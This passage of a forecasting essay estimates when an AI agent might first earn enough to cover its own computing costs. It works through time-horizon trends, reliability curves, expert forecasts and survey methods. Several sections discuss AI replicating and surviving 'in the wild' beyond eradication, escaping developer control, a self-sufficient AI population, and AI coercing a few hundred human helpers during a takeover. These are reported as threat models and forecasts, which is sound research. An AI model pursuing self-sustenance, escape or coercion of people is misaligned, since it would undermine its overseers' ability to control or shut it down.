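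"Never" here means that greater reliability alone can't close the gap, although cheaper models could. If an attempt cost $15 instead of $30, the agent would make about $3.30 a job at its current reliability, even after paying $10 for failed bids. But its competitors could use the same cheaper models, and if they drove the price of the job down to $25, the agent would again have to succeed every time to break even. An economic forecast therefore has to predict how quickly the agent's costs will fall relative to its prices, which a chart of model abilities doesn't show.

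Costs also depend on the size of the job. METR has tried to measure this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. If other work follows the same pattern, an agent has the best chance of supporting itself on many small jobs, for which the cost of finding customers matters most.

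### Does reliability really halve?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed steady decay in 2025, after noticing that METR's results looked much like radioactive decay: an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task had roughly a 25% chance at two hours. Gus Hamilton later fitted the same data about equally well with a curve on which the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, and Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. In this version

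P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

where k = 1 gives steady decay and a smaller k means that an agent which survives the early stages becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton's estimates of k are roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the steady-decay assumption, under which doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies about 21% on tasks twice as long, but they achieved 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but they achieved 13%. Assuming steady decay therefore seems to underestimate success on long tasks, at least for the work that OpenAI gives its agents.

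The flatter curve doesn't prove that agents become steadier as they work, because a mixture of easy and impossible tasks would flatten it in the same way. METR reports that on tasks of about its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Which explanation is right matters to an agent with a small balance, because retrying an impossible job wastes money. An agent that could recognise the jobs it always completes, and bid only for those, would make $10 on each $40 job before the cost of bidding. Choosing jobs well may be worth more to it than another doubling of its horizon.

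Replacing steady decay with k = 0.7 raises the predicted chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. With a 16-hour horizon, the chance of completing a 160-hour project rises from about 0.1% to 3%. With an eight-hour horizon, the chance of completing a four-hour job falls from 71% to 65%, so the freelancer in the example has to wait longer.

| Cost of winning each job | Success rate needed | Horizon needed and wait, steady decay | Horizon needed and wait, k = 0.7 |
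|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75% | 9.6 hours; 5 weeks | 14 hours; 3.5 months |
| $5 | 87.5% | 21 hours; 6 months | 42 hours; 10 months |
| $9 | 97.5% | 110 hours; 16 months | 450 hours; 25 months |
| $10 | 100% | None; never | None; never |

The waits are calculated from a horizon that starts at eight hours and doubles every 131 days. The shape of the curve roughly doubles or triples the wait in the first row, but the cost of winning work affects the wait far more in both columns.

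The table also supports the objection in Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability. A business with thin margins needs a success rate far above 50%. Naam's copy of METR's chart puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 4 hours for 80% reliability, a quarter of its horizon at 50%. Requiring 80% therefore delays the forecast date by two doublings, or nearly nine months at the 131-day pace.

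### Which ability comes last?

A third method is to list the abilities a self-sustaining agent needs, estimate when AI will have each one, and take the latest date. The list might include opening accounts, finding customers, doing the work, managing money and recovering when something breaks.

Abilities can reach the same level years apart even if they all improve at the same rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurement beyond software to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in these areas grew exponentially at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an agent's horizon for finding customers is a hundredth of its horizon for coding, and both double every 131 days, its horizon for finding customers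 will reach today's coding horizon in about 2.4 years.

Judgement may well be the slowest ability to improve. Redwood Research thinks it is improving considerably more slowly than agents' general abilities. Redwood estimates that on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, models' 50% horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. An agent can write tests for such a project and correct its work until they pass. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

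Deciding what to sell, and to whom, requires judgement, and feedback is slow. An agent can't run a test suite on a business idea, and it can't tell from an unanswered email what went wrong. This fits what happened with the agents that people have already released. Several could produce a book or a program, but hardly anyone bought what they made.

An agent also needs accounts, and whether it can get them depends on decisions by banks, marketplaces and governments. A platform can tighten its identity checks overnight or start admitting agents, and forecasters have no steady trend to extrapolate for such decisions. They can estimate when models will be able to run a shop, but they have to guess when one will be allowed to open a bank account in its own name.

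Multiplying the probabilities of the abilities on such a list gives the chance of having them all only if the abilities are independent, and most of them depend on the same models. If each of five abilities has an even chance of being good enough by the end of 2028, multiplying gives about a 3% chance of having all five. But suppose there is a 50% chance of fast progress, in which case each ability has a 90% chance of being ready, and a 50% chance of slow progress, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each ability still has an even chance overall, but multiplying within each case and averaging the results gives about a 30% chance of having all five. If the five always arrived together, the chance would be 50%.

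When multiplying the chances of several abilities, it is safer to estimate each chance assuming the earlier abilities are already in place. A forecaster who knows that agents can find customers and manage money should be much more confident that they can also recover from a broken login page. The result can still be misleading, because a long list of abilities may include steps an agent could avoid, such as opening a bank account when its customers will pay in cryptocurrency, and a short list may leave out the hardest step.

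### What earlier technologies suggest

Comparisons with earlier technologies don't rely on a detailed account of how agents work, so forecasters can use them to check the other methods. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Moore's law held for more than 50 years, which shows that an exponential trend can last a long time. But it predicted only the number of components on a chip, and forecasting the first self-sustaining agent is more like predicting when somebody will invent a particular product with those components.

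Driverless cars are a less encouraging comparison. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course without drivers, but Waymo didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in Phoenix. A fifteen-year gap after the first agent earnings would put self-sustaining agents around 2040. It is reasonable to expect a shorter gap, because a car has to be safe almost every time and needs a regulator's permission, whereas an agent could sustain itself without being reliable, popular or licensed. Starting another agent when one fails also costs almost nothing.

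When no comparison fits well, a forecaster can use the record of failure so far. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2) after n years without success. Counting from the first Spore.fun agents in 2024 gives two years of failure, a 25% chance in the next year and an even chance by late 2029. Counting from METR's 2023 tests gives roughly three years of failure, a 20% chance in the next year and an even chance by late 2030. The rule doesn't account for better models or the growing number of attempts, so its dates are probably too late, unless the obstacle is one that better models don't remove.

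### Many attempts at once

The first success is likely to come well before the typical agent can support itself. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%. In the earlier extrapolation, a single agent had a 50% chance of completing the 160-hour project in June 2027. With a hundred independent attempts, each needs only a 0.7% chance of success to give a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance of success decays at a steady rate as tasks get longer, an agent needs a time horizon of about 22 hours to have that 0.7% chance. The same trend reaches 22 hours in June 2026, a year earlier.

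That date has passed without a documented success, so the calculation probably leaves something out. Perhaps there have been few serious attempts. The average one of the 81,000 iLands agents uses far less computing than a month-long project with a leading model would need. Software horizons may also greatly overstate agents' ability to run a business. Or an agent may have succeeded and nobody has published its accounts.

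The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. Thousands of agents that run on the same few models will tend to produce similar ideas and make the same mistakes, and one change to a website's sign-up form can stop them all. A forecaster can allow for this by first estimating the chance that any agent could succeed under present conditions. Suppose that chance is 40%, and that if success is possible, each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. The overall chance of at least one success is then about 25% after a thousand attempts and about 40% after 81,000. More attempts of the same kind can't raise it above 40%. A few hundred agents with different models, products and markets could increase the chance of success more than another 80,000 agents that email researchers.

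Each new agent that offers the same essays or research help also makes it harder for the others to find customers, so p may fall as n rises.

With enough agents, some will also appear to succeed by luck. If an agent with no lasting advantage has a one in a thousand chance of covering its costs in a given month, about 81 of the 81,000 would do so. Only about one in a million would do so two months in a row, if each month's luck were independent. A forecast that requires only one profitable month could therefore come true by luck alone.

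## When do individual experts and forecasters expect it?

Experts rarely forecast when an AI agent will first earn enough to cover its own costs. They give dates for more dramatic events, such as AI that escapes its developer's control, AI research without human researchers, or AI systems that could outlive humanity. *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is typical. Clark gives precise odds for the automation of AI research, but says only that companies run entirely by AI systems may "eventually" emerge. One likely reason is that most of these forecasters study large-scale risks, which don't include an agent that earns enough to cover its computing costs of, for example, $7 a month.

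### Survival and replication

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known date range in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, an April 2024 interview on The Ezra Klein Show. When asked how far away two danger levels in Anthropic's safety policy were, Amodei said he thought the lower one could arrive that year or the next, and the higher one, ASL-4, "anywhere from 2025 to 2028".

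Anthropic hadn't finished defining ASL-4 at the time. According to a transcript of the interview, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei expected it to cover both AI that greatly strengthens a state's military capabilities and models "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild". A press report, and a play-money market based on it, *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*, applied the dates to the ability itself. Amodei said only that models *could* be *close* to the ability by then, which could be true even if no agent survives in the wild by the end of 2028.

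Two later remarks by Amodei are more general and give no new date for replication. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take a year or two. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". The Indian Express reports that he has since called for a voluntary global slowdown in AI development. A slowdown would presumably delay replication.

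Commenters in a 2026 discussion on the online forum LessWrong gave more direct forecasts. One predicted that by the end of 2026 the internet would have a self-replicating AI agent that people could not eradicate "despite our best efforts", though it would hardly affect daily life. Another expected the same around July 2027. A third gave a 30% chance that it had already happened, arguing that an agent can easily support and copy itself and is hard to get rid of once it does.

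These are forum members' guesses, not based on any model or data. The 30% estimate is also hard to check because the commenter had a small agent in mind, which could go unnoticed. The reasoning also doesn't fit the evidence very well. The OpenLife and iLands agents had great difficulty supporting themselves, even though people supplied their accounts and some of their money.

"Despite our best efforts" is also a demanding condition. Other commenters doubted that anyone would try their hardest to remove an agent that quietly wrote blog posts, but expected people to hunt determinedly for one that caused visible trouble. An agent might therefore last for years because nobody tried very hard to remove it.

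In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of the year some population of AI systems would be outside all human control and able to withstand a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy or recapture it. This is a far stricter version of the same event. The commenter who expected an ineradicable agent in 2026 could accept that figure without contradiction, because an agent that survives when nobody pursues it may still be far from able to withstand a military attack.

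### Full automation of AI research

Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. Clark means a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, training its own successor. If it doesn't happen in 2027, the 60% figure implies a chance of about 43% in 2028.

Clark's evidence comes mostly from tests of the skills that AI researchers use. In CORE-Bench, an agent must use a published paper's code to reproduce its results. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Agents did less well at fine-tuning small open models. Their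 versions scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for versions made by human researchers.

Clark argues that AI can automate its own development without brilliant ideas, because most progress comes from making a system bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. But Clark also thought that some research probably needs creativity and that AI had not yet shown it in a major way, which is why the figure for 2027 is only 30%. If 2028 ends without automated research, Clark would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental flaw and that people will have to invent a way past it.

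In the spring of 2026, Redwood Research put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. That was about half of Clark's figure but almost double Redwood's earlier estimate of 15%. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had set AI agents to work on several large projects. On software that was easy to test, they completed work that would have taken a person 3 to 12 months. On an AI research problem, they made about a week's progress at most, because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Greenblatt agrees with Clark that AI is very good at the engineering, but they disagree about how far engineering alone can advance research.

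Greenblatt and Clark also mean different things by automation. Greenblatt's figure is for AI so capable that firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. Clark would count a model that trains its successor, even if it takes much longer than a human team would.

Both estimates predate METR's November report of an almost twofold speed-up at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so Redwood's figure might well be higher now.

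The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. Its forecasters all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given a median of about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Because one report moved his median by three years, it can't have been precise to within a year or two. The group's forecasts had changed less earlier in the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, hardly changed the group's dates.

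| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Firing the leading company's technical staff would slow progress by less than 25% | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | Firing the researchers would slow progress by about 5% | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor by itself | 30% for 2027; at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
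| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher exists | Likely in 2027 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher exists | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

METR found, however, that people at Anthropic still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Naam also points out that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

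None of these forecasts is about an agent that supports itself. An AI that automated all of OpenAI's research would run on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. It wouldn't need customers, and it would stop if the company switched it off. An agent that covered its costs by selling portraits wouldn't need to be able to do research, so either kind of AI could appear first.

Automated research would still make self-sustaining agents more likely by producing better models faster. It could also produce AI systems that escape human control and then have to keep themselves running. Lifland now worries that people could lose control of the future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, has warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi.

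### A self-sufficient AI population

In her predictions post, Cotra gave a 2.5% chance to self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026. The main route she imagined begins with AI that beats the best human experts in every field. That AI would quickly redesign industrial production so that it could run everything it needed with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots then being made, or with other machines already in use. With less than four weeks of the year left, nothing like this has happened.

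Her longer-term forecasts are much bolder. In Planned Obsolescence she wrote that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten (by early 2036). She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that research will be automated first, producing AI that can learn physical skills from very little data. The remaining work would mainly be building and deploying enough robots. Her median is early 2030 for AI contributing more to research than all human researchers, and mid-2032 for AI contributing more than people to producing AI, which includes everything from chip factories to power stations. Greenblatt's medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although his second milestone also requires AI to contribute more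 than people to winning wars. Bare self-sufficiency should come no later than these production milestones, since AI that couldn't produce anything without people could hardly be contributing more than they do.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about robots and driverless cars for years, expects a far longer wait than Cotra. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gave less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra's probability is above 50% by early 2036, while Lee's is below 10% even by early 2046.

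### Robot hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots aren't much use yet. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is software, as she thinks it was for driverless cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A robot can dance, but picking up something fragile takes precise force, and human hands have far better touch sensors and finer control. Collier mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors to collect the training data they would need. The usual reply is that other sensors could make up for the missing ones, as radar and lidar do for driverless cars.

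Letting skilled people operate today's robots by remote control could show whether the robots' hands or their software are the limit. If a person could repair a pump this way, the hands would be good enough for that job and the software would be the problem. If not, smarter AI wouldn't help until the hands were improved.

Lee worries more about robots' durability than about their hands. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. But a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

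If a robot works for f days between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot r days, the robots spend about r/f of their working time on repairs. With weekly breakdowns and one-day repairs, that is a seventh of their time, which a robot population could sustain. If each repair takes a week, repairs fill all of their time, even without counting the work of making spare parts.

Lee calls a robot that fails every week uneconomic, which is true for a factory owner who can hire a person instead. A self-sufficient AI population wouldn't have to compete with human wages, so it could get by with much worse robots. But Cotra's milestone also requires the robots to be in place before the people disappear, and companies won't build millions of robots that lose money. Lee's objection is therefore a better argument that the robots won't be deployed than that self-sufficiency is physically impossible.

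### Building enough robots

Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of a satisfactory robot were doubling every year. He agreed that production and cost become predictable at that stage, but said reliability does not. Ten years ago, he said, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

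The following figures depend heavily on the growth rate. They assume that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and that none wear out.

| Annual growth in production | Robots after 10 years | Time to 100 million robots | Time to 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 million | 21 years | 27 years |
| Doubling | 10 million | 13 years | 17 years |
| Tripling | 295 million | 9 years | 11 years |

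Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Ten million humanoid robots could replace 40 million people working 40-hour weeks, but only if the robots almost never stopped for charging or repairs. Yearly doubling would therefore just about fit Cotra's ten-year forecast if the robots were very durable. Otherwise, the forecast would require faster growth or a way to manage with fewer humanoids.

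Lee's best example of slow growth is Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunch along pavements. After seeing them six years earlier, he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company is now much larger, but its robots are still far from everywhere, perhaps because they need maintenance and the profit margins are low. The example shows that a working robot doesn't guarantee rapid growth, but it is less informative about chip factories, where a shortage of production gives companies a much stronger reason to automate.

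### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like the exact settings that stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Collier added that a shortage of trained people keeps hampering American attempts to build chip factories. Lee wasn't sure that replacing workers would speed up an existing factory, and assumed that most routine tasks there were already automated. He agreed that being able to build more factories would be profitable.

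That concession supports Cotra's argument, because if scarce expertise limits new factories, a system that captured it would be extremely valuable. But an AI company training such a system would need access to the machines and the people who run them, and chip makers have good reasons to keep their methods secret.

AI systems would also have limited time to learn before their existing chips wore out. Suppose those chips lasted eight years. The systems would survive if they could restart chip production in three years, but if it took twenty, most would have shut down long before. They would also have to make more than chips. Collier pointed out that a factory relies on thousands of components from suppliers with less incentive to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of that work, so her answer depends on the robots arriving in time.

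### How many people would still be needed?

Cotra proposed an easier milestone, in which AI runs its own production with the help of about a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that AI could direct human labour this way a decade or more before robots could replace it. But he thought the milestone would require far more people, probably tens of millions, though he later became less sure of the number.

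His reason is that the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole or squeeze into a crawl space to connect a cable. Even if robots did 99% of the work at every site, each might still need a person nearby for the last 1%.

If the AI industry depends on 20 million people today, automating 99% of the work would still leave 200,000. To get down to 1,000, robots would have to do 99.995% of it. Waymo had a similar problem with the last fraction of a percent, which took years. This difficulty is probably Lee's strongest point, but it is weaker if the AI systems have no human customers. They could then abandon sites that are hard to automate, closing most of the world's mines and telephone lines and keeping only the ones they need.

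The number of helpers matters to Cotra because it affects the risk of a takeover. An AI system that needed ten million helpers would have to keep much of society working, while one that needed only a few hundred could perhaps coerce them or find enough volunteers.

### Unfamiliar technologies

Lee also wondered whether robots made of steel and plastic can ever match the human body at some tasks. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. A cut finger also heals by itself, and manufacturers have no equivalent.

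Cotra answered that humanoid robots may not be the only route. Highly intelligent AI could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, bypassing the robot factories. She found it hard to say this was very unlikely. Lee accepted that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thought the solution might need an entirely new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

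No trend line could settle this, because the technology doesn't exist. Much depends on whether such research is slow because it lacks good ideas, which AI might supply quickly, or because experiments take time. Anyone who thinks this route is unlikely should expect self-sufficient AI later than Cotra does, even if they agree with her about robots.

### What would change their minds?

Asked what they would watch over the next two to three years, Cotra and Lee both pointed to progress in robotics. Cotra would expect a longer wait on the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress, or if automation didn't take over more of the work of making chips and power. She would also like to see graphs of humanoid robot production and of how quickly robot hands are improving. Lee would expect a shorter wait if the cost, capability and ease of repair of humanoid robots improved faster than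 he expects. A rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't especially good.

But they would disagree about what it means if, as is plausible, factories fill up with specialised machines, such as arms bolted to the floor, while humanoids remain rare. Cotra would count that as progress, because AI would need fewer people to keep it running. Lee would take it as a sign that people remain essential, since somebody would still have to carry parts to the machines and repair them.

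Cotra also wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people it still needs (her current guess is tens of millions) and track how that number changes.

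## What do surveys of experts say?

No major survey appears to have asked experts when an AI agent will first cover its own costs. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the closest thing to a running record of expert opinion. Through it, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked several hundred experts five or six questions about AI roughly every month since June 2025. The institute's summaries of its recent waves on AI research, timelines, risks and benefits include no question on self-sustaining agents. Forecasters therefore have to start from experts' answers to other questions and adjust for the difference.

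The closest question, which the panel answered in late 2025, was when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. AI would presumably do most of the work in such a company, but up to five people would still direct it and fix what breaks. A valuation also reflects what investors hope for, and may be far more than the company earns.

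The two milestones also differ greatly in scale. The average iLands agent uses 23 cents of computing a day, or about $84 a year, and an agent could earn that long before three tiny companies are worth $10 billion each. The companies could also come first, if agents turn out to be excellent employees but poor at managing without an owner. So 2032 doesn't set an earliest or latest date for a self-sustaining agent.

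### Dates for more capable AI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote describes a stricter standard, top human performance.) Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this, if it happens at all.

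The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These years are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying by 80% gives the chance that it happens by each date: about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% only in about 2057. (This is approximate, since the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year.)

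An agent could support itself while falling far short of AGI. Even a system that meets this definition of AGI might not be able to support itself, because it would lose money on every job if it cost five times as much as a human worker and charged the same rate.

In the same wave, panelists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, which looks late. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, while the survey was still open (a little less than the four hours on Naam's copy of the chart). Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or six months at one doubling every 131 days. Progress would have to slow sharply for 2030 to be right. The milestone also doesn't test whether a model can find customers.

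Survey questions about harm are less useful for forecasting when a self-sustaining agent will appear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Panelists mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, neither of which requires a self-sustaining agent. In a late 2025 survey by MIT researchers, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). One participant worried that nobody could audit hundreds of linked agents spread across continents, but the survey was about how much damage AI might do, not how long an agent could last.

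The risk wave included one forecast relevant to the date. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could keep the best models away from independent agents, though an agent running on a few cents a day would probably use a cheap model anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next wave, held in June and July 2026, which covered health, wealth and life satisfaction.

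### Who answers the questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys people whom a policymaker might plausibly consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Of the 4,013 such people in the sampling frame, 280 completed at least one of the first three surveys. The response rate was about 7% overall, ranging from 3.5% in industry to 11% in policy. Other routes, such as recommendations from people already invited, brought the total to 339 experts. About 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, answer the same questions.

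Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, so their answers are more careful than those in most polls.

With 93% of the frame missing, the obvious worry is that the people who answered differ from those who didn't. In two respects they clearly did. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers. Roughly speaking, each employee of a top AI company counts 18/8 = 2.25 times, and each person with ties to effective altruism counts half. (The actual method adjusts for several characteristics at once.)

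The weighting hardly changed the main results, which is somewhat reassuring. But researchers can only weight by characteristics they have recorded. If people who find AI exciting are more likely to answer a long survey about it, whatever their age or employer, weighting by those characteristics won't remove the bias.

### How many answers become one number

For most quantities, each LEAP panelist gives the values that the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The headline figure is usually the median of the 50% values. To find it, the researchers weight the panelists' answers, sort them from lowest to highest and take the middle one. One expert who answers "the year 3000" has little effect on the median. The median can also include answers of "never", which an average of years can't.

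A median can hide a split between experts who expect early and late dates. Suppose nine experts say when they expect the first self-sustaining agent, and their answers are 2027, 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2060, 2065, 2080 and never. The median is 2029. If the expert who said 2029 reads about the iLands agents' empty order books and changes the answer to 2060, the median rises to 2060, although the other eight haven't changed their minds.

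Averaging probabilities is less fragile. Suppose each expert in the early camp gives a 90% chance that a self-sustaining AI agent will appear by the end of 2030, and each expert in the late camp gives 5%.

| Way of combining the nine answers | Five early, four late | Four early, five late |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2029 | 2060 |
| Median chance by the end of 2030 | 90% | 5% |
| Average chance by the end of 2030 | 52% | 43% |

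No one in the group believes 52% or 43% either, but someone who trusts all nine experts equally and has no other information could reasonably adopt the average. If that person used the medians in the same table instead, one expert's answer would determine whether they considered the agent almost certain to arrive by 2030 or almost certain not to.

LEAP's experts disagree a great deal. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours in 2030, but a quarter said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. A quarter of the experts thought that most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter thought less than 10% would. Across all the questions where panelists gave a range, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total spread came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from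 disagreement between them.

LEAP's best-known figure, 23%, is the panelists' average forecast of what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, out of three scenarios for AI called "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". The report originally described it as the chance that the average expert gave the rapid scenario. Those are different, because an expert who is sure that progress won't be rapid, but expects a fifth of colleagues to call it that, would answer 20%, and so would an expert who sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that everyone agrees on it. The blogger titotal showed the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now describes the figure as a forecast of the panel's vote. The AGI forecast also depends on a vote, but for that one panelists gave the probability of a majority, which is closer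 to what most readers want to know.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Its latest survey with published results appears to be from late 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon" (reply to AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences responded (PYMNTS, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*). About 15% of those contacted took part, twice LEAP's rate.

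Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In 2022, 738 researchers had put the 50% date at 2060. The 2023 respondents also forecast the full automation of all occupations, giving a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The gap between their 50% dates for tasks and occupations is hard to explain except by the wording of the questions, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

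AI Impacts combines answers differently from LEAP. Some respondents give the probability of the event within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. The average reflects a minority's very early or very late dates better than a median would.

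LEAP's experts were noticeably more cautious than those surveyed by AI Impacts, even though the two dates, 2050 and 2047, are close. The AI Impacts figure is a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that beat people at everything, including physical work, for less money. LEAP's figure comes to about a 40% chance by 2050 of something much easier, which excludes physical work and allows five times the human cost. LEAP's experts also answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress. The averaging may explain part of the difference, as may LEAP's inclusion of economists and policy researchers and the need for a majority of the panel to agree.

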